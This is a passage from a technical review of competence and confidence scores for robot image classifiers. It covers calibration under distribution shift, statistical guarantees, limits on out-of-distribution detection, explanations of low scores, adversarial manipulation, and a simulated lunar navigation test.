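Finally, they tried to choose a threshold that would guarantee a given accuracy. They used familiar images to learn how the probability of an error rises with each score, then accepted only inputs whose estimated probability of error was below the classifier's usual error rate. With ViM, the classifier was at least as accurate on accepted images from most new domains as on familiar images, but the threshold often accepted few images. With the largest logit as the score, it accepted more images, but accuracy often fell short, especially on TerraIncognita. The relation between score and error learned from familiar images may not hold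 in a new domain.

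## Can the score be read as a true probability?

Most of the comparisons so far tested only how well a score ranks predictions. A robot that follows Chow's rule also needs the values to be right, and even a perfect ranking doesn't ensure that. For example, a classifier might read 100 signs, with a score of 0.99 for each of the 80 it gets right and 0.97 for each of the 20 it gets wrong. The AUROC is 1, but a robot that acts on every score above 0.95 will act on all 100 readings, including the 20 wrong ones. A threshold of 0.98 would avoid every error, but finding it requires labels.

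### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between score and accuracy over bins of predictions, depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 100 predictions score 0.92 and are all correct, while another 100 score 0.98 and only 90 of them are correct. With ten bins of equal width, all 200 fall in the same bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.08, so the ECE is 0.08.

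Narrow bins can inflate the ECE because each holds fewer predictions. If the true accuracy in every bin is 90% and each bin has 25 predictions, the observed accuracy will miss the true one by about 5 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated score gets an ECE of about 5%. With 2,500 predictions per bin, the ECE falls to 0.5%.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). This score needs no bins, but it also improves when the classifier becomes more accurate, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

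### ALICE's calibration experiment

Average precision, the main metric in Rajendran and LeVine's paper, measures only how well the score ranks predictions, so they ran a separate calibration experiment. They sorted predictions into ten bins by ALICE score and checked whether the scores in each bin matched how often the model was competent. They did this at several stages of training and for several error functions, and concluded that the score is an "automatically calibrated probability" of competence. It isn't clear whether they used images from CIFAR-100, as stated in the text, or CIFAR-10, as stated in the figure's caption.

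The version of Rajendran and LeVine's paper that went to reviewers had a different experiment, which compared the score with the tolerance $\delta$. One reviewer objected that this is not what most readers understand by calibration, and that it was "rather misleading" to call the score well-calibrated and interpretable. The reviewer wanted the score to be calibrated, or at least possible to calibrate, in Guo and colleagues' sense. Rajendran and LeVine replied that they had replaced the experiment, and the ten-bin test is much closer to what the reviewer asked for. The area chair's decision does not mention calibration, so it doesn't show whether the new experiment resolved the objection.

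The new experiment is the right kind of test, but probably an easy one, because Rajendran and LeVine describe no shifted or unfamiliar images in it. When every image is familiar, the term omitted from the lower bound is zero, so the product should equal competence.

The experiment may also be a weak test of the in-distribution factor. If ALICE compares distances with those of the whole training set, this factor is close to 1 for familiar images. The ALICE score is then nearly equal to the transfer classifier's estimate, and good calibration mostly confirms that logistic regression works well on familiar data. If ALICE instead uses only the distances of each class's own members, the factor averages about 0.5 on familiar images. The scores would then be far too low, which doesn't fit the reported result.

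### Why calibration can fail after a shift

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, and the group can change when the robot moves. Suppose half of the signs with a score of 0.9 are sharp, with a competence of 0.99, and half are blurred, with a competence of 0.81. The group's accuracy is 90%, so the score is calibrated. On a foggy day, nine in ten of these signs are blurred and the accuracy drops to 83%, although the competence of each picture hasn't changed.

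New classes, such as 20 km/h signs in a new town, also lower a group's accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on the training roads can't account for either change, because the validation images contain neither the fog nor the 20 km/h signs.

A score equal to each picture's true competence would stay calibrated in fog, because every picture with a score of 0.9 would have a competence of 0.9. Tests on shifted data are therefore a much better check on a competence score than tests on familiar data. In a new town, the in-distribution factor is supposed to lower the score, but the right reduction depends on how common unfamiliar signs are there.

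*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared uncertainty methods under such shifts on a large scale. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the study found that temperature scaling works on familiar data but often fails under even a moderate shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* reports that the study also found calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up.

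### Recent measurements

Much of the later research used artificially damaged images, but Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as wildlife cameras in new places, scanners from other manufacturers and differently stained tissue. For single models, the best remedy was to add photographs of textures to the familiar calibration images, about one for every ten, and fit the temperature to the mixture. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. It probably works because the textures belong to none of the classes, so including them leads to a higher temperature, which lowers all the confidence scores. On several tasks, the remedy made calibration on familiar images worse.

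They also tested density-aware calibration, which resembles the competence product. It adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far the image's feature vectors lie from those of the training images. It helped substantially on mammograms, worsened calibration under shift for some combinations on stained tissue, and had little effect on many of the other tasks. So lowering confidence on unfamiliar images doesn't reliably make the confidence more accurate.

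Starting from a large pretrained network helped regardless of the calibration method, and so did averaging three networks. For these ensembles, it was better to calibrate each network before averaging and to leave out the textures.

Lehmann and colleagues' linear classifiers on fixed features are built like a transfer classifier, so their results are directly relevant to conditional correctness. On two sets of overhead colour images, the ECE was about 2% in clear conditions. Under heavy simulated cloud, it rose to 25% for networks pretrained on everyday photographs and 44% for networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images. In selective classification tests at the highest cloud level, average accuracy was 15%, but the classifiers still accepted nearly every image. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not fix this. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud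 but tripled it on clear images.

The satellite networks' feature vectors also moved less under such damage than those of the other networks, although they lost just as much information about the class. That is a problem for a familiarity factor based on distances between feature vectors, because the distances may barely change while the predictions become wrong.

Cloud changes how an image looks. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) instead studied clear images of known classes whose subtype was missing from training. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be given images of others. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, first on seen subtypes and then on unseen ones.

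| Classes | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad ImageNet categories | 91% / 61% | 93% / 82% | 3% / 22% |
| 17 kinds of living thing | 89% / 57% | 93% / 84% | 5% / 28% |
| 26 kinds of object | 84% / 45% | 88% / 72% | 4% / 27% |
| 25 biological orders | 76% / 64% | 87% / 83% | 10% / 19% |

Accuracy fell much further than confidence in every row. The drop was smallest for the biological orders, where the network had learned from 3,427 species. Using different bins barely changed the results.

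Su and colleagues then damaged images of the seen subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on the unseen subtypes. Confidence was more sensitive to the damage than to the new subtypes, falling by 17.3 points on average compared with 9.9. The AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors was also lower on the unseen subtypes, by 0.05 for the biological orders and by 0.15 to 0.18 elsewhere. Temperature scaling can't fix this because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling hardly changes.

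In principle, the in-distribution factor could correct the overconfidence. On the unseen subtypes of the ImageNet categories, it would have to average about 0.74 to bring the average confidence of 82% down to the accuracy of 61%. But Su and colleagues found that softmax, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance were poor at flagging the unseen subtypes. These networks had been trained from scratch. Pretraining reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

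### A lower bound should err in one direction

If the competence score is a true lower bound, it should look miscalibrated on unfamiliar data. Each input's competence is at least its score, so the expected accuracy for any group of inputs is at least the group's average score. In a plot of accuracy against score, every bin should lie on or above the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

ECE is the wrong measure for testing a lower bound, because it ignores whether the score is above or below the accuracy. If a group of snowy signs has an average score of 0.57 and an accuracy of 85%, the bound holds, but the group adds as much to the ECE as one with a score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 57%, where the bound fails. PaRCE's rule for choosing $z$ has a similar problem, since it matches the average score to the accuracy, which is the right target for an estimate but not for a lower bound.

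A better test is to look for bins where accuracy is too low. Suppose 100 predictions have scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 80 are correct. If the true accuracy were 90%, 80 or fewer would be correct in about one of every 500 such tests. It is therefore very doubtful that the score is a lower bound, even if this was the worst of ten bins.

Passing the test is weaker evidence. A bin with an average score of 0.90 could hold equal numbers of predictions with competences of 0.99 and 0.85. Its accuracy would be 92%, so it would pass, although the score is too high for half of the predictions. Testing separately by weather, location and predicted class would reveal some of these cases. A score of zero for every input would also pass, so the usefulness of the scores has to be measured too.

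### Guarantees for groups of similar scores

With labeled examples, developers can replace a group's score with a statistical lower limit on its accuracy. Suppose 50 predictions have similar scores and 48 are correct. The observed accuracy is 96%, but the true accuracy could easily be lower. If it were 88%, we would still see 48 or more correct about 5% of the time. The exact binomial method therefore sets the lower limit at 88%, with 95% confidence. With 480 correct out of 500, the limit would be 94%.

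Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, turned this into a guarantee for all the bins at once. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard from learning theory. The method sorts held-out predictions into $K$ bins and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the accuracy in each. To keep the total chance of error to at most $\alpha$, it allows each bin a chance of $\alpha/K$, split equally between the interval's lower and upper limits. For 48 correct out of 50, the lower limit is then 0.86 with a single bin and 0.81 with ten.

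The method assumes nothing about how good the original score is, so developers could use it with any competence score. If the score is useless, every bin will have about the same accuracy. But the calibration examples must come from the distribution that the robot will encounter, and Park and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in the inputs. Limits computed on familiar images are therefore not guaranteed to hold for unfamiliar ones, unless the calibration set includes unfamiliar images in realistic proportions. The guarantee also covers only a bin's average accuracy, so individual predictions may have a much lower competence.

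Another reviewer of Rajendran and LeVine's paper found this kind of statement missing. The paper uses the language of PAC learning to define $\delta$-$\varepsilon$ competence, and the reviewer pointed out that a definition in those terms should come with bounds that depend on the sample size.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead gives a set of classes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the simplest version, developers look at held-out signs and find the softmax score that the true class reaches in 90% of cases, with a small correction for the number of signs. If this score is 0.15, the set for a new sign contains every class that scores at least 0.15. A clear sign might get the set {30} and a blurred one {30, 80}.

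The method works with any classifier, but it too assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The 90% is again an average. If the set always contains the true class for clear signs but only half the time for the one sign in five that is blurred, the overall rate is 90%. So when a set contains a single class, that class isn't necessarily 90% likely to be right. For a 20 km/h sign, the set can't contain the true class.

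Shifts break this guarantee too. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested conformal methods on damaged ImageNet images, and the standard method failed in every case. Versions designed for shifts did better, but they got worse as the damage increased, and developers have to state in advance how large a shift to allow for.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) used increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images to test prediction sets meant to include the true class 80% of the time. Sets calibrated on clean images tended to miss the true class too often as the noise increased. A method that also used unlabeled noisy images reduced this problem but produced larger sets.

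### Guarantees for a single input

Ideally, a robot would have a guarantee for the picture in front of it. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that even a weak form of this guarantee is mostly unattainable without assumptions about the data. The theorem applies to any outcome that is either 0 or 1. If 1 means that the classifier was right, the probability of a 1 for a given picture is the classifier's competence on that picture. The weak guarantee is an interval that contains the competence on a new picture 95% of the time, on average over pictures, whatever the distribution.

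The same picture almost never appears twice, so test results can't show how likely a classifier is to be right on a particular picture. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of test pictures. It might have a 0.9 probability of being right on each one, or it might always misread a random 10% of them and always read the rest correctly. The test results would look the same in both cases, because one trial per picture can't distinguish a 90% chance from a certainty. To be valid in both cases, an interval for the probability of being right on a given picture has to contain 0.9 in the first case and the true value, 0 or 1, in the second.

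Barber calculates a minimum average length for such intervals, which holds however many examples the developers collect. If competence is 0.9 for every picture, the minimum is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 for a competence of 0.95 and to 0.1 for 0.99, so the intervals can be short only if the classifier is almost always right.

Asking for only a lower limit doesn't help much. In the second world, 10% of pictures are certain to be misread, and the only valid lower limit for them is zero. The method is allowed to fail on 5% of all pictures, so it must give a limit of zero to at least half of the misread ones. Since it can't distinguish these from the rest, it must give a limit of zero to at least half of all pictures.

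Assumptions can rule out the second world. If competence follows a logistic formula in a few features, quadrupling the number of examples typically halves the error of the estimate. A weaker assumption is that pictures with similar features have similar competences. An estimate from the nearest examples then has a typical error proportional to $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, for $n$ examples and $d$ features. Halving the error takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many examples, which is 4,096 times as many for ten features and more than anyone could collect for 512. Fewer examples are needed if the feature vectors lie near a surface with few dimensions, because the error then depends on only those dimensions, but developers have to assume this too.

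### Can a detector learn what is unfamiliar from familiar examples?

Similar limits apply to the in-distribution factor. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 results, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call OOD detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that it is not learnable if all pairs are allowed, because the two distributions may overlap. This holds for both AUROC and the error rate, so even a good ranking can't be guaranteed.

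For detectors based on ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a detector could in principle see every familiar input and reject everything else. The number of possible digital images is finite, but no training set could come close to covering them. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single detector to work everywhere, though their theory is more favourable where unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

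*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) identifies more cases in which detection is possible. In one, familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance apart. A detector can then safely accept any input within that distance of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly enough. Often, though, nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough. Neither condition holds for the cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, whose feature vectors overlapped.

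Despite these theorems, competence scores may be accurate in practice, for example where unfamiliar objects really do look different from familiar ones. But developers cannot establish this from the training data alone, and a good result on one set of unfamiliar images doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. They need labeled examples from the place where the robot works, and stronger claims require more examples. To show with 95% confidence that a group of predictions is at least 95% accurate, they need 59 correct predictions in a row. To show at least 99% accuracy with the same confidence, they need 299. If the robot moves to a new town, or the first snow falls, they have to collect new examples.

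## What causes a low score, and what can a system do about it?

A low competence score is a reason not to rely on a prediction, but a system can't tell from the score alone what to do instead. For example, if an astronaut at the left edge of the image causes the low score, a robot can drive to the right. If the whole image is too dark, changing course won't help, but a longer exposure might.

### Finding the regions behind a low score

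Pohland and Tomlin compared five ways of finding which parts of an image lower the Gaussian version of the score. One of them, cropping, divides the image into a grid. The other four use a standard algorithm to split the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels.

- **Cropping** computes a competence score for each grid cell as if it were a whole image. Cells with low scores count as causes.
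- **Masking** hides everything except one segment and computes the score of what remains.
- **Perturbation** does the reverse, altering one segment and leaving the rest. If altering the astronaut raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7, and altering the sky leaves it at 0.2, the astronaut is the likelier cause.
- **Gradients** computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel and averages it over each segment. Where the derivative is large, small changes to the pixels would change the score a lot.
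- **Reconstruction** hides one segment and has an autoencoder fill it in. If the result differs greatly from the original, the segment is probably unfamiliar.

Pohland and Tomlin hand-labeled the regions that showed something absent from training. They then measured the share of pixels that each method correctly marked as familiar or unfamiliar. The table gives this accuracy, followed by the average time per image, for the lunar, speed-sign and park datasets.

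| Method | Lunar | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71% / 1.54 s | 22% / 24.27 s | 38% / 0.26 s |
| Masking | 84% / 0.15 s | 48% / 5.17 s | 35% / 0.30 s |
| Perturbation | 84% / 0.12 s | 84% / 5.16 s | 38% / 0.33 s |
| Gradients | 82% / 0.07 s | 84% / 0.32 s | 77% / 0.13 s |
| Reconstruction | 96% / 0.08 s | 92% / 0.11 s | 76% / 0.05 s |

The first three methods share the problem of creating images unlike anything in the training set. A patch of ordinary sky surrounded by black may get a low score because of the black. Replacing an astronaut with a grey patch may just swap one unfamiliar object for another. On the lunar images, masking often attributed less of the low score to the unfamiliar objects than to their surroundings.

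These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pixels is unfamiliar. On the speed signs, only the "2" of the 20 km/h sign counts as unfamiliar, and the published detection rates imply that it covers about 3.5% of the pixels. A method that marked every pixel as familiar would therefore be about 96% accurate, which is better than all five methods. On the lunar images, where roughly 15% of the pixels are unfamiliar, it would be about 85% accurate, slightly more accurate than every method except reconstruction.

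Separate rates for familiar and unfamiliar pixels are more informative. On the lunar images, reconstruction found 89% of the unfamiliar pixels and correctly passed 99% of the familiar ones. On the speed signs, it found 58% of the pixels in the "2", but only 26% of the pixels it flagged belonged to that digit. Gradients often attributed more of the low score to the "0" than to the "2". In the park, both methods tended to miss gravel, which was new but looks like the dirt and short grass in the training images. Averaging their outputs raised the share of unfamiliar pixels found to 90%, but lowered the share of familiar pixels passed to 62%.

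The reconstruction method finds unfamiliar regions without using the competence score, so some of those regions may not affect the score. The gradient method instead finds the pixels to which the score is sensitive, and these may look ordinary.

The gradient method could also separate the score's two factors. Because the score is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \hat C(x) = \log \hat p(\hat c \mid h) + \log \hat P(D \mid x).$$

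The derivative is therefore also a sum of two parts. One could map the pixels that make the class ambiguous, and the other could map those that make the image unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin combine both parts in one map and leave separating them to future work.

Ordinary explanation tools, such as Grad-CAM, can't replace these methods. They highlight the regions that led a classifier to its prediction, and a classifier can base its prediction on the ground and ignore the astronaut. Pohland and Tomlin tried ten of these tools on the lunar images, and none found more than 39% of the unfamiliar pixels.

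### PaRCE's regional maps

Pohland and Tomlin later adapted the reconstruction method to produce regional maps for PaRCE. A network fills in each hidden segment from its surroundings, and PaRCE's formula turns the reconstruction loss into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier labels only the whole image, so a segment's score is better read as a measure of familiarity than as the probability that a label is correct.

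The table compares PaRCE's maps with the best of seven other methods for locating anomalies in images. It shows how well each separated unfamiliar pixels from the pixels of familiar images. The last two rows give the share of familiar pixels that each method would flag if it had to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | Lunar | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, PaRCE | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
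| AUROC, best rival | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Familiar pixels flagged, PaRCE | 6% | 54% | 94% |
| Familiar pixels flagged, best rival | 7% | 42% | 39% |

Of the methods compared with PaRCE, PaDiM did best on the lunar images and speed signs. It fits Gaussians to the features of small image patches. Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching did best on the park images, where it was also about twenty times as fast as PaRCE. It trains one network to imitate another on familiar images, then looks for places where the imitation fails.

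At the 95% setting, PaRCE's map for the park images is no better than a random map, which would flag 95% of the familiar pixels. But PaRCE's whole-image score detected unfamiliar park images very well, so a robot could detect that something in the picture was new without being able to locate it.

Pohland and Tomlin attribute the weak result to the segmentation algorithm, which often divides complex scenes in odd ways. The unfamiliar material may also have been easy to predict from its surroundings. In the regional paper's park images, about two thirds of the pixels were unfamiliar, so the area around a hidden segment often shows the same new material. A network may be able to fill in pavement it has never seen by continuing the pavement around it. Leaves and branches are much harder to predict, even though they are familiar.

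### Images that would have scored higher

Maps can't explain a low score that comes from a property of the whole image, such as brightness or noise. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* instead generates a counterfactual, a similar image with a high score. If the counterfactual is darker than the original, for example, the original was probably too bright.

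The most direct method starts from the original image $X$ and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce

$$-\hat C(X') + \gamma\, d(X, X'),$$

where $X'$ is the altered image, $d$ measures how different the two images look, and $\gamma$ sets the price of a visible change. It stops when the score passes a threshold. A second method uses the same procedure but measures the change in the classifier's feature vector instead of the visible change.

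The other three methods use PaRCE's autoencoder. One takes the autoencoder's copy of the image, which tends to look like the training data. Another adjusts the image's code until the decoded image has a high score. The last finds the held-out familiar image with the most similar code and decodes that code.

The test used 600 low-scoring images from each of the lunar and speed-sign datasets, 100 for each of six causes: unfamiliar content, brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation. Each cell in the table gives success, perceptual loss and Fréchet inception distance (FID). Success is the share of images whose counterfactual scored above the threshold. Perceptual loss measures the visible change, with 0 meaning none. FID measures how far a set of images is from a set of real familiar ones, so a lower FID means more realistic images.

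| Method | Lunar | Speed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0% / 0 / 10.8 | 0% / 0 / 29.8 |
| Adjust pixels, limit visible change | 80% / 0.02 / 12.4 | 98% / 0.01 / 83.6 |
| Adjust pixels, limit feature change | 81% / 0.13 / 11.0 | 96% / 0.02 / 80.1 |
| Autoencoder's copy | 89% / 0.59 / 2.6 | 75% / 0.49 / 8.7 |
| Adjust code | 98% / 0.59 / 2.6 | 100% / 0.47 / 8.5 |
| Most similar familiar code | 99.5% / 0.60 / 2.5 | 91% / 0.53 / 9.2 |

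The three autoencoder methods make large changes to the image, but these often correct the actual problem by removing noise, restoring normal brightness or erasing astronauts. Their success rates are high partly because PaRCE gives high scores to images that its autoencoder copies well, and these images come from that same autoencoder.

### Naming the cause in words

The researchers then asked a multimodal language model, the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, to explain each low score in a sentence. Their prompt described the training images and the competence estimator. In one condition the model received only the original image, and in the others it also received a counterfactual from one of the three autoencoder methods. The researchers judged by hand whether each answer named the true cause.

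Without a counterfactual, the answers were right for 19% of the images in both datasets. With one, they were right for 35% to 37% of the lunar images and 29% to 31% of the speed signs. The 19% is only slightly above the 17% that a model would have scored by always answering "pixelation", since the six causes were equally common. LLaMA came close to doing this, and was right on 91% of the pixelated lunar images and 98% of the pixelated signs, but on no more than 10% of the images with any other cause.

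Most of the improvement was on noisy images, where accuracy rose from 6% to between 73% and 82% for the lunar images and from 10% to between 64% and 74% for the signs. Counterfactuals helped somewhat with astronauts and structures, raising accuracy from 8% to between 21% and 28%. They didn't help with the 20 km/h signs, where LLaMA named the unfamiliar digit in 2% of cases without a counterfactual and at most 1% with one, even though the counterfactuals usually replaced the "2" with a familiar digit. LLaMA also sometimes reversed the explanation, for example by giving low contrast as the cause when the original image had too much contrast.

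After fine-tuning on 3,000 labeled examples per dataset, LLaMA no longer needed the counterfactuals. Without them, it was 98% accurate on the lunar images and almost 100% accurate on the signs. But the training examples covered the same six causes as the test, so this was close to an ordinary six-way classification task. A robot that met a seventh cause, such as a cracked lens, might get a confident but wrong explanation. LLaMA 3.2 is also a small model from 2024, so its results before fine-tuning are weak evidence of what current multimodal models could do.

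### Raising the score without making the image familiar

The first method in the counterfactual table is a poor way to explain a low score, but it shows how easily someone can manipulate one. It pushed 80% of the low-scoring lunar images and 98% of the speed signs above the threshold with changes that had a perceptual loss of only 0.01 to 0.02. The altered lunar images were no more realistic than the originals, and the altered signs were much less realistic.

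Many of the new scores on the speed signs were wrong. Only 10 of the 600 images stayed below the threshold, so at least 90 of the hundred 20 km/h signs must have passed it. The classifier has no class for 20, so its predictions for those signs were still wrong unless the changes turned the "2" into another digit, which is unlikely with so little visible difference.

Small changes to pixels can have a large combined effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and raising any one of them by 0.01 either raises or lowers a logit by 0.0005. If an optimizer moves each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by 5. If each value instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the logit would typically change by about 0.05.

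Most of the increase in the speed-sign results may have come from the softmax score, which PaRCE uses without any correction. The autoencoder's codes for the altered signs were almost identical to the original codes, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction), but the similarity for the classifier's feature vectors was only 0.54.

These changes require access to the model's derivatives and control over individual pixels. Dust, rain and ordinary camera faults aren't chosen to raise the score, so the result doesn't mean that high scores are usually wrong. But a high score is weak evidence that a prediction is correct when someone is trying to fool the system. Developers who train a network to increase its own competence score run a similar risk, because training could raise the score through the same shortcuts.

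### Two kinds of attack

Rajendran and LeVine expected the ALICE score to be low on adversarial images, because many of its components were among the best ways of detecting such images, but they had not tested this. Whether the score is low depends on what the attacker is trying to change.

Some attacks aim only to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image may then have an unusual feature vector, which a familiarity score could detect. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen OOD detectors against such attacks and rated only two as even partly robust, the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version. Since ALICE also uses the Mahalanobis distance, this gives limited support to Rajendran and LeVine's expectation.

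Other attacks target the detector. An attacker can raise the score of an unfamiliar image so that the system accepts it, or lower the score of a familiar one so that the system stops unnecessarily. The pixel changes to the 20 km/h signs are an example of the first. PaRCE and the Gaussian version of the competence score were both designed to be differentiable. This is useful for explanations, but an attacker with access to the model can use the same derivatives to find these pixel changes.

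*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes a defence against both attacks that raise an image's familiarity score and attacks that lower it. The method makes many copies of the image with random noise added, computes a familiarity score for each and takes the median, which one extreme score barely changes. It also measures how much the scores vary, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to be less stable. If the median is high enough, the image gets a bonus, which is larger when the scores vary less. Under attack, the method's AUROC was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

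More noise gives more protection but makes detection worse on unattacked images. The defence also takes more computation. PaRCE needs about 0.03 seconds for one lunar image, so 25 noisy versions would take about 0.7 seconds if the robot processed them one at a time. The median of several competence scores would still lie between 0 and 1, but with the stability bonus, the score could no longer be interpreted as a probability. Neither Stoica and colleagues nor Lorenz and colleagues tested the ALICE score or PaRCE.

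### Driving around unfamiliar objects

Pohland and Tomlin tested how a robot can use the scores in their simulated lunar landscape. A vehicle with a front-facing camera had to reach goals near astronauts, a habitat and sets of ladders, none of which appeared in the classifier's training images. The planner sampled 128 short paths at a time. The baseline version chose among them by progress toward the goal and direction, without using competence.

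The other versions reacted to scores below 0.8. With only the whole-image score, the vehicle backed up for a second and then turned for a second. With a map of regional scores, it could either back up and turn away from nearby low-scoring regions, or project the sampled paths onto the map and discard those that crossed a low-scoring region. If no paths remained, it backed up and turned. Two versions used both kinds of score and consulted the map only when the whole-image score was low.

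Each version made ten trips in each of five scenarios. The paper's summary and detailed tables have different results for the four versions that use maps, so this report's table includes both. Each cell shows the share of trips that reached the goal in time, followed by the share with at least one collision.

| Scores used | Response | Summary | Average of the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% / 70% | 62% / 70% |
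| Whole image | Turn | 10% / 4% | 10% / 4% |
| Regional | Turn | 90% / 10% | 84% / 8% |
| Regional | Choose path | 88% / 8% | 92% / 16% |
| Both | Turn | 88% / 2% | 76% / 10% |
| Both | Choose path | 100% / 4% | 92% / 14% |

The whole-image score prevented most collisions, largely because it kept the vehicle from making progress. The score doesn't indicate where the unfamiliar object is, so the vehicle backed away even when the route ahead was clear. This was clearest when the vehicle had to drive up to the front of the habitat. Without any competence score, it completed all ten trips without a collision. With the whole-image score, it never arrived, presumably because the unfamiliar habitat was in view whenever the vehicle faced its goal.

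Regional maps solve this problem by letting the vehicle keep an unfamiliar object in view and drive past it. The choice of response matters most in narrow places. When the vehicle had to pass between two sets of ladders, the version that used both scores and turned away never reached the goal, because turning away from the ladders on either side also meant turning away from the gap. The version that chose a path succeeded on nine of ten trips.

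In both sets of figures, maps greatly reduce collisions while keeping most trips successful. The detailed tables show no clear advantage from adding the whole-image score to path selection, since both versions reached the goal on 92% of trips and their collision rates differed by one trip. Speed may be the best reason to use both. In this experiment's software, the whole-image score took 0.03 seconds and the regional map 0.42 seconds, so the vehicle saves time by computing a map only when it needs one.

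"Success" also includes trips on which the vehicle hit something and carried on. In the scenario with a route around both sets of ladders, the version with both scores and path selection reached the goal on nine of ten trips but collided on five. Pohland and Tomlin give two reasons for the remaining collisions. The vehicle can hit an object that has just left the picture, because its camera has a narrow field of view and it has no memory. The scores can also be wrong.

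The improvement might look smaller against a better baseline, because this one's planner considers only the goal and does nothing to avoid obstacles. A vehicle with a depth sensor, or one that used PaDiM's maps instead of PaRCE's, would be a stronger comparison. PaDiM located unfamiliar lunar regions about as well as PaRCE, although using it would require choosing a threshold for its scores, which don't run from 0 to 1.

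Pohland and Tomlin describe the planner as keeping the probability of error below a chosen limit, but the lowest score on a path is not the probability that the whole path is safe. Suppose that $p_i$ really is the probability that region $i$ is safe. Then

$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{every region is safe}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i .$$

The planner judges a path by its lowest regional score, which is the upper limit on the probability that the whole path is safe. If a path crosses five regions with a probability of 0.9 each, its lowest score is 0.9 and it passes the threshold of 0.8. But the probability that all five regions are safe is only 0.59 if they are independent, and it could be as low as 0.5. A more cautious planner would use this lower limit. The regional scores also measure familiarity rather than danger, so a familiar boulder could get a high score and a harmless but unfamiliar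 marking on the ground could get a low one.

### Repairing the image or retraining the model

Avoidance doesn't help if the whole image is bad. The counterfactual paper suggests that a system could use the explanation to correct the image, for example by reducing its brightness, and then classify it again. Correcting brightness is sensible, but automatic repair can be dangerous when the unfamiliar thing is really in the scene. The autoencoder's counterfactuals remove astronauts from the lunar images and replace the "2" on a 20 km/h sign with a familiar digit. The higher score would apply to the repaired image, not the real scene, so a robot that relied on it might confidently read the sign as 30 or drive into the astronaut.

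Low scores can also guide later training. Rajendran and LeVine propose asking people to label the examples on which the model is least competent. The two factors should stay separate here, because new labels help with unfamiliar signs but not with unreadable ones. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that robots explore unfamiliar regions deliberately and carefully to learn about them, instead of always driving around them.

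### From whole images to objects

Most robots need more than one label per image. An object detector draws a box around each pedestrian or car, and a segmentation model labels every pixel. In 2019, Rajendran and LeVine named both tasks, along with predicting continuous quantities, as future work, and Pohland and Tomlin did the same in 2024. PaRCE's regional maps locate unfamiliar parts of an image but don't estimate whether a detector's boxes are right.

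The general definition of competence extends to boxes quite naturally. The error could be one minus the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A tolerance of 0.5 would then accept any box with an overlap above one half. The calculation is harder than for classes, though, because there are infinitely many possible boxes $y$. ALICE's sum over classes becomes an integral,

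$$P(D \mid x)\int \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{E}(y,\hat f(x))<\delta\big]\; p(y \mid x, D)\, dy ,$$

and the system needs a calibrated distribution over where the true box might be.

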